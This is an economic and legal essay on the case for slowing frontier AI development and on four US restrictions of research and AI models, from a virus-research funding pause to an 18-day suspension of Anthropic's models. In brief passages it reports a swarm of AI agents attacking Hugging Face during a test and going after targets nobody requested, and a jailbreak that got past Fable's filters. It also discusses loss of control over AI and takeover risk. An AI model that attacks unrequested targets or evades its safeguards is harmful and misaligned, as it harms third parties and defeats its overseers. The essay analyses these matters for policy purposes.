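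In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology calls for a slower rollout. They assume that greater capability makes misuse more damaging. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a permanent mistake does far more harm than a short delay. The result reverses when the potential harm is smaller than an industry's output, and faster growth then favours faster adoption.

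Companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early. The ideal remedy is a different tax for each industry, but the government may not know enough to set these taxes. A cruder option is to let low-risk industries use the technology freely and keep it out of the riskiest ones until a set date. This preserves most of the benefits and is much milder than a general slowdown.

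The result of this model depends mostly on the passage of time, because society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may teach people things that waiting does not, which would favour experiments in a few industries. The model is also about adopting AI, so it gives weaker support for slowing AI research. Finally, it assumes that growth does not exceed the rate at which society discounts the future, and the 10% growth in Jones's model would violate that assumption.

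In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both by scaling up a technology, which reveals what it does but may be irreversible, and by waiting, which reveals some dangers but postpones the gains. They propose an adaptive speed limit, under which a regulator uses the latest evidence to cap how far a company may scale up in each period. Companies may go as far below the cap as they like. For instance, the regulator might let companies double the computing power behind their largest model this year, then let them triple it if tests go well or hold it there if they go badly.

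Suppose a regulator works out the development path it would choose if it controlled a technology itself, and makes that path the company's cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society then does at least as well as it would under direct control, whatever private information the company has. They assume that the company is more willing to take risks than society, either because other people suffer part of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains. If such a company still chooses to go slower than the cap, it has probably seen something worrying, and its caution also benefits everyone else.

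They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have a reason to abandon. This matters because companies ignore a threat they expect a government to drop. But the theorem does not determine how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because people had learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which had done no significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

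### People who cannot wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyses the effect of delay on people now alive. It compares building an AI far more capable than any human to having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die without some medical revolution, and such an AI might bring one.

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching the AI raises life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%. For example, if people had 40 years left without the AI and 1,400 years after a successful launch, a 3% chance of success would give them an average of about 42 years. This does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable, because the calculation counts the thousandth extra year as equal to the first and ignores how the gains and losses are distributed. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety can improve with time and later years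 of life can count for less. Accepting a high risk is still often the best choice in these models, and giving priority to the worst off further shortens the optimal wait before launch.

Delaying a technology can be worthwhile even if the technology would give those who live to see it an enormously longer life. About 0.75% of people die each year, so a year's delay benefits the average person if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.75% of its current value. The delay would have to raise a 90% chance to about 90.7%, or a 25% chance to about 25.2%. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying within the year would want to wait only if the delay raised the 90% chance to certainty. The young and the old would therefore disagree about the same policy, as they might have over school closures during the pandemic.

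The best plan under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before using it fully, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Researchers could study the finished system during the pause. The plan requires developers to build the system without losing control of it and then actually pause.

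In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and warns that a final judgment would have to include other important factors. The omission matters a great deal, because the loss from extinction at least doubles if the people of one later generation count as much as those alive today, while a year's delay still takes only present lives.

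### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. The regulator would cap the monthly hazard rate of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It would also promise not to delay any level of capability by more than a year, since a foreign rival could otherwise take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

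Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group supposes that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped. It also supposes that a regime of outside risk assessors would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan uses that reduction to estimate how productive safety research is.

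The test of the two promises takes four steps:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.049 for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, so safety research must make the model about 57 times safer.
2. That takes 5.8 halvings of the danger.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
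4. The regulator has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

The promises are therefore compatible in principle, but no policy can fulfill both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30).

One policy is for the company to put everything into safety for a year, then follow its original development path twelve months late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, development then needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to improving safety. This policy works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that threshold and 2% at the assumed productivity, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario.

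In exchange, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. This average includes a complete shutdown for the first 30 months, which would also stop doctors and scientists from using the company's existing models to look for cures. Gan finds versions with smaller losses, and the companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving computing power from customers to safety without any delay.

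| Plan | Delay | Services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
| Take computing power for safety from customers, mostly early on | None | 11.5% of the services due in the first 18 months | 51% |
| Cheapest plan that learns first, at the assumed productivity | 7.5 months | 4.1% over five years | 8% |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare computing power into safety | 12 months | 13% over five years | 8% at 69% of the assumed productivity, 2% at the assumed productivity |

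The plan without delay is the mildest, but it leaves most of the risk in place. The 7.5-month plan is probably the better choice if Gan's estimate of productivity is right. The year-long plan protects against the possibility that research is less productive than estimated.

Gan reports lost services and risk separately, not in a common measure, but a break-even calculation can roughly compare them. Suppose AI services are worth an average of $20,000 a year to each American, so that losing 13% of them over five years costs $13,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, reducing the chance that everyone dies by 0.13 percentage points is worth the same amount. Gan's plan cuts the chance of losing control of AI by 67 percentage points. Even if the risk at full speed were only 1%, cutting it by the same proportion would be worth nearly $90,000 per person, assuming that losing control would kill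 everyone.

The case for slowing innovation rests on the uncertain assumption that safety research works. If it achieves nothing, some slowdowns increase the risk, because people are exposed to dangerous models for longer. One proposal sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety. In Gan's version, safety gets 25% and research on more capable models gets only 7.7%. If safety research is useless, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring companies to do their research with older models, as another proposal does, raises it by 16.8 points.

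The timing of a pause also matters. Three-quarters of the danger in the scenario arises in the last three months. Pausing for a year at the start and moving research capacity to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15%. If later models make safety research more productive and early lessons lose some of their value, the best time to pause is after about nine months, which is closer to Bostrom's advice.

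Other forecasters estimate much lower risks. Gan cites a group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk, the productivity thresholds stay the same, but the benefit of a slowdown shrinks. Risk also accumulates under a monthly ceiling, so an industry that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe.

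### Amodei's proposals and their critics

In the September essay, Amodei argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling advanced systems. Two developments in 2026 changed his mind. AI began to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed that a swarm of agents could work together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He believes that if researchers used an extra year or two to make models safer, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

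The essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

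*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an outline for legislation in November. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced models. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because its benefits would be lost.

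The danger that rivals catch up limits how long a country can slow down alone. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. The leader might therefore be able to take one extra year without foreign cooperation, but probably not a second. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls. If those talks fail, the United States could give up innovation in a longer pause without making the world's most advanced AI any safer.

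A second objection is that established companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an uncontrolled race is dangerous and that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. If they earn far less than the engineers beside them, they will want jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from the industry's own backers. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose large fines.

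Karpf wrote before the November essay, which answers part of the complaint by calling for legislation. But a company can gain from a law as well as from a voluntary code. A cap on the most advanced models restricts the leading companies first, so it is a poor way to crush small competitors, whereas audits and paperwork cost small companies relatively more. A legislator who shares Karpf's suspicion could keep the cap, exempt small developers from most of the paperwork, and have a public agency choose and pay the evaluators. Karpf's objection is a reason to change who writes and enforces the rules, but it gives little reason to think that the present speed is right.

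The third objection is that the benefits arrive late, and Amodei's own forecast makes this objection serious. If AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, a year's delay might lead to tens of millions of deaths. Fewer people would die if companies slowed only the development of new models and kept providing existing ones to hospitals and laboratories. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress, so his version should lead to fewer deaths than a plan that denies customers access for 30 months.

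### When would a slowdown cost too much?

These analyses use different values and different pictures of the danger, so they set different conditions for calling a slowdown disproportionate.

| Analysis | A slowdown costs too much if |
|---|---|
| Jones, applied to a delay | A year's wait lowers the risk by less than about 0.1 percentage points if AI brings only growth, or about 0.5 if it also doubles lifespans |
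| Acemoglu and Lensman | People can easily undo the harm or prevent misuse |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The cap is tighter than the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself |
| Bostrom, in the simplified version above | A year's wait improves the chance of success by a smaller proportion than the 0.75% of people who die in it |
| Gan | Safety research is unproductive, or the delay outlasts the lead over rivals |

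None of the numerical thresholds for a one-year delay exceeds one percentage point. Someone who thinks AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe should therefore favour a year's delay if it would remove even a tenth of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, removing a tenth lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points. That is roughly enough to justify the delay if AI brings only growth, but too little if AI also doubles lifespans. So people who disagree about how fast to develop AI may share the same values and differ only about how large the danger is or what researchers could do with the extra time.

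Each additional year of delay also needs its own justification. Suppose the risk is 10%, a year of delay is justified only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.5 percentage points, and safety research halves the remaining risk every year. The first year removes 5 points, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. The fifth would remove only 0.3, so the delay should end after four years. If a year of research removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk, the first year would break even and the second would fall short, removing 0.475 points.

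## How do actual limits on research and AI models fare?

Officials who restrict a technology rarely have estimates as detailed as Gan's, and some have to decide within hours. Six questions help to judge a restriction: how strong was the evidence of danger, did the restriction reduce that danger, was a milder one available, what burdens did it impose, who could review it, and when did it end? The answers differ greatly across four American cases: a funding pause for research on dangerous viruses, an order that took two AI models offline, a draft law on stopping such models, and a request that two companies pause their research on cryptography.

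### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to learn what would make them more contagious or more deadly, which is known as gain-of-function research. They hope to recognise threatening strains in nature sooner and to prepare vaccines and drugs. The danger is that an altered virus infects a laboratory worker, who passes it on. In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, as NSABB (2016) records. (The NSABB is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts.)

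The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby had estimated the danger that year from the record of laboratory accidents. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one such infection would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%, which gives each laboratory a yearly chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of starting one. They assumed that the pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people and calculated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis. Both ends of that range use the higher probability, and with the lower one it would start at 200 deaths. At $10 million a life, even 200 deaths would mean an expected cost of $2 billion a year for a single laboratory.

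Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose experiments with bird flu had started much of the argument, used the same accident data and calculated that a laboratory like his would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. His estimate is at least three million times lower, mainly because of the precautions in his own laboratory. Fouchier (2015) explains in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* that only trained staff may enter, and that they work in pairs when handling animals, do every experiment inside closed cabinets, wear masks and have been vaccinated against the virus.

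The failure rates of precautions like these can be multiplied together only if the precautions fail independently. Five independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail together one time in ten billion. But a fire, an exhausted team or a worker who hides a mistake can defeat several of them at once.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, answered that a record without infections is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the infection rate is r per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infection in n laboratory-years is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3, so the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n. After 2,000 laboratory-years without an infection, this upper limit is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% they had originally used. They added that workers had caught infections in high-containment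 laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories usually under-report such accidents.

Fouchier's figure may be reasonable for his own laboratory when everything works, but a government makes rules for all laboratories. An estimate that small can also be much too low if there is even a slight chance that the model behind it is wrong. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000, and that if the model is wrong, the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

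### What Gryphon found, and what the pause achieved

During the pause, the National Institutes of Health commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, according to NSABB. Casagrande led the eight-month study, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016), which compared altered viruses with natural strains. It found that most alterations would not make a virus a greater pandemic risk than the 1918 influenza strain, but a few would. Even with the most contagious influenza viruses, only a small minority of accidents would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become a pandemic. Theft and sabotage deserved as much attention as accidents, because staff, unlike the public, are under medical surveillance.

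Casagrande's team also found that some of the coronavirus work was essential for developing drugs and studying the disease in animals. Other benefits could be gained in safer ways, such as computer modelling, which carries no risk of infection.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on Gryphon's figures for the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind starts a pandemic, which range from 0.002% to 0.1%. Gryphon thought that a laboratory outbreak of natural influenza could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. This implies between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year. If natural pandemics kill 20 million people once a century, or 200,000 a year on average, the research would have to prevent between 0.04% and 40% of those deaths to make up for its accidents. Good vaccine research could easily prevent 0.04% of them, but almost certainly not 40%.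 Gryphon described the benefits without counting the lives they would save, so its assessment doesn't show whether the research was worth the risk.

Nobody measured how much the pause reduced the danger. It applied only to federally funded research, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research. On that assumption, even a complete American halt would leave three-quarters of the risk in place unless other countries followed. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said in 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and the agency had later exempted ten of them. That is a small number, though some of the lost work might have been valuable.

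A milder alternative was to judge each project separately. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) draws on the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments to argue that researchers should put lives at risk only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method can provide them. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and adopted a similar rule. A panel in the health department would review risky proposals and consider, much like a court at the necessity stage, whether a safer method would answer the same question equally well. After an overly broad pause, the new rule may have been too narrow, since the panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years.

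The Biden administration prepared a wider policy that was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the deadline. The suspension was to last at least until they finished, so delays could prolong it indefinitely, even for projects the finished policy would allow.

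The first pause had the better review, since the NSABB discussed Gryphon's work at public meetings and outsiders could criticise it. However, Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* of having less than a month to respond to a thousand pages.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a few organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters meant to block that kind of work. Three days later the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either version. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not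 check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's filters. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that the government had warned Amodei and that he had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official said the company could have avoided the order by taking the first warnings more seriously, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered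 export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

Anthropic is an interested party, since it sells the models and had just filed to go public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer can block every such bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly all new models. A person close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything and told Fox Business that officials demanded in the first call that it take Fable down but gave no details.

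Both sides accept that someone got past the filters and disagree mainly about how much it mattered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists had already signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

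Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress in July that officials had made their own assessment of the models' risks, but he did not say what they had found, according to S&P Global (2026). They may have known of something worse than the bypass, or may have thought that one bypass made others likely, but the public record does not show either.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order reduced the danger very little, because an attacker could have used a rival's model instead. It did lead to a better filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the old ones did not create an emergency.

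### Could the government have done less?

The obvious milder step would have been to ask for the filter to be repaired while Fable stayed online, but the two sides dispute whether officials tried this. Officials could also have exempted trusted users from the start, an exemption they granted for Mythos on 26 June. For future models, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests a published control with technical thresholds, so that every developer knows what will trigger it.

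The AI policy researcher Helen Toner would instead have each company's most capable internal models assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she points out that before a model is released, it can leak or insiders can misuse it. A ban on foreign customers doesn't stop insiders who are American citizens, and a review just before release is likely to be rushed.

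The best argument for the order, which Loveless (2026) explains in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that officials who think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities should stop access quickly and settle the technical merits later. That is reasonable for a few days but gets harder to defend as the ban continues. If 100 million people each valued Fable at $1 a day more than the next best model, three days without it would cost them $300 million, and 18 days would cost $1.8 billion. If the feared cyberattack would do $100 billion of damage, a three-day ban would have to lower its probability by 0.3 percentage points to break even, and an 18-day ban would have to lower it by 1.8 points. Experts can often reproduce a reported bypass within three days, and the government would then have known whether to expect a reduction that large.

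Nobody has published the ban's actual cost. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* reports that Legion, a legal technology company, claimed in a lawsuit that every day of the ban disrupted its product and operations. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which limited the damage. The order may have done more harm by creating uncertainty, since any company that sells access to powerful software from American servers now has to wonder whether it could receive a similar letter.

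### A secret letter and an unanswered legal question

The legal basis was also doubtful. Export controls traditionally cover goods, designs and source code that leave the country or that a foreigner receives. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never obtains the model. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless considers the government's legal framework plausible on its face, especially for the numbers that make up the model.

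The order was also much broader than its stated reason justified. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a specified group of countries, then applied it to foreign nationals everywhere. In the Belmarsh case, British judges found a power over foreigners too narrow for the danger the government described. By contrast, under this order a Canadian lawyer lost access because of a danger attributed mainly to Chinese and Russian spies. The government could answer that spies use false names and borrowed accounts, but that would justify restricting Americans' accounts too.

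Some observers suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge. Earlier in the year, it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* asks why officials singled out one developer, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But on 26 June, a second developer limited its new models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. This suggests that Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, though a request is much milder than a ban.

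Review of the order was weak throughout. Commerce can issue this type of letter privately and without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review export licences, did not have to approve it. Legion, represented by lawyers from Spencer Fane, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the models returned, according to the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge therefore decided whether the order was lawful, and Commerce could use the same legal theory again.

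The letter's licence requirement lasted until Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. An order that expired after a week unless a judge renewed it would have forced the government to produce its evidence sooner and made it harder to use a ban as leverage for promises that no law requires.

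### Rules written before the emergency

Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay saying that the government should be able to block dangerous models. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes a procedure with three steps:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assess AI developers and their most advanced models. The developers may pay them, but not according to the result.
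2. Evaluators who find an imminent danger report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department can then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use.

The judge could issue a blocking order if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The draft would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, and would keep other federal agencies from suspending a model under the same framework.

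Fifty casualties is a low threshold by the standards of catastrophic risk, close to the death toll of the London bombings. The requirement that harm be imminent is much more demanding. Under the draft, a judge could block a model that will almost certainly help to kill 60 people next week, but might have to allow one that has a 1% chance of killing 100 million people at some point in the next five years. The second model causes a million deaths in expectation, nearly 17,000 times as many as the first. American courts struggle with slow dangers in free-speech cases for the same reason.

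The reported wording also leaves out how probable the harm must be. If a 0.1% chance of 60 deaths were enough, the expected loss would be $600,000 at $10 million a life, far too little to justify taking a popular model offline. If judges demanded near certainty, they would almost never act. A rule could avoid both errors by lowering the required probability as the possible death toll rises, with some minimum so that a tiny chance of an enormous death toll wouldn't be enough (the problem known as Pascal's mugging).

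The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the test an "absurdly high bar" and thought the bill would leave people less safe than no bill. Novara Media reports that several AI safety advocates agreed the bill would weaken existing protections. Their complaint is strongest on timing. If evaluators assess a model every 90 days, a danger that appears at a random time will exist for about 45 days on average before the next assessment, and the 72-hour period begins only when that assessment is complete. Karpf's doubts about evaluators' independence also apply, since developers may pay the evaluators.

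Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the thresholds came from California law and that the government would keep its other powers. He also accepted that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds. Their origin in California law is only a partial defence, because a threshold used to decide which risks a company must plan for can be too high for deciding when a government may step in.

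Other critics distrust Anthropic or the government more than they distrust the models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. The libertarian Cato Institute, which published the essay, urgently wants limits on the government.

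The June order lends some support to Londono's warning, which the draft bill would partly address. Under the bill, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that Fable posed an imminent danger and that a better filter would not remove that danger. On the evidence now public, it would probably have failed. But the draft reportedly leaves the government's other legal powers in place. If those include export controls, an official who expected to lose in court could send another letter instead.

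*Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons report of November 2026, takes up the same problems of acceptable risk, powers to stop a model and digital rights. Each depends on the others. A government that can stop a model on weak evidence needs tighter limits on how long the stop lasts and whom it affects. A sensible combination would let officials suspend a model for a few days on plausible evidence, but require them to prove much more to a judge before extending the suspension. Evaluators could then raise an alarm before finishing an assessment, and a false alarm would interrupt service for days instead of weeks. Amodei's November proposals for pacing AI would add earlier controls on development, which matter because a blocking order comes only after the dangerous model exists.

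### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Cryptography protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages, and both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had discovered.

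OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies have a commercial interest in continuing, and outsiders can't check their reassurance without seeing the findings. Publishing the findings, however, could itself help people develop such attacks.

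Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued in an essay that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking, someone else may find a weakness first and exploit it quietly.

Past cases provide some support for both sides. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers while designing an American encryption standard. After talking to the NSA, they strengthened the standard against it and kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. The method stayed secret for about sixteen years, but few people outside governments and large companies studied ciphers in the 1970s, while many more do now, with AI to help them.

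The value of a pause depends heavily on how soon others would make the same discovery. Suppose replacing a weak cipher everywhere takes three years, and a hostile group has a 20% chance each year of finding the weakness independently. The group then has a 49% chance of finding it before the replacement is complete. If a pause delays the American discovery by a year, and therefore the replacement too, that chance rises to 59%. The pause could still be worthwhile if a thief was likely to steal the American findings, or if the research produced attacks much faster than engineers could replace the ciphers.

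Restricting the most dangerous findings, which the companies say they have already done, is milder than stopping the research and leaves them free to look for stronger ciphers. The NSA may have good reasons for wanting more, but it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it sometimes benefits when a weakness stays secret. A reviewer not involved in breaking foreign communications, such as a panel of cryptographers with security clearances, would be better placed to decide which discoveries to disclose and when. The reported request included no such reviewer, and because it was not an order, the companies had nothing to challenge in court.

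### The answers side by side

"Not public" marks an answer that the public record does not supply.

| | Virus research, 2014 pause | Fable and Mythos order | Anthropic's draft bill | Cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strong was the evidence of danger? | Real accidents, but risk estimates millions of times apart | A bypass existed; the government's own assessment is not public | Evaluators would have to find an imminent risk; the required probability is unclear | The companies confirm weaknesses; the details are not public |
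| Did the measure reduce it? | Not public; it reached only federally funded work | It led to a better filter; any effect on attacks is not public | Not yet law | The companies announced no pause |
| Was a milder one available? | Yes, review of each project | Probably, a repaired filter or earlier exemptions | The government would have to show that there was none | Yes, restricting the findings |
| What did it cost? | 21 projects stopped, ten later exempted; the value lost is not public | 18 days of service; the total is not public | Evaluators' fees and any wrongful suspensions; no estimate | Possibly slower repairs; no estimate |
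| Who could review it? | An advisory board, at public meetings | Nobody beforehand; the only known lawsuit ended without a ruling | A federal judge | Not public |
| When did it end? | December 2017; a new suspension began in May 2025 | 30 June 2026, when Lutnick withdrew it | The length of a blocking order is not public | Not public |
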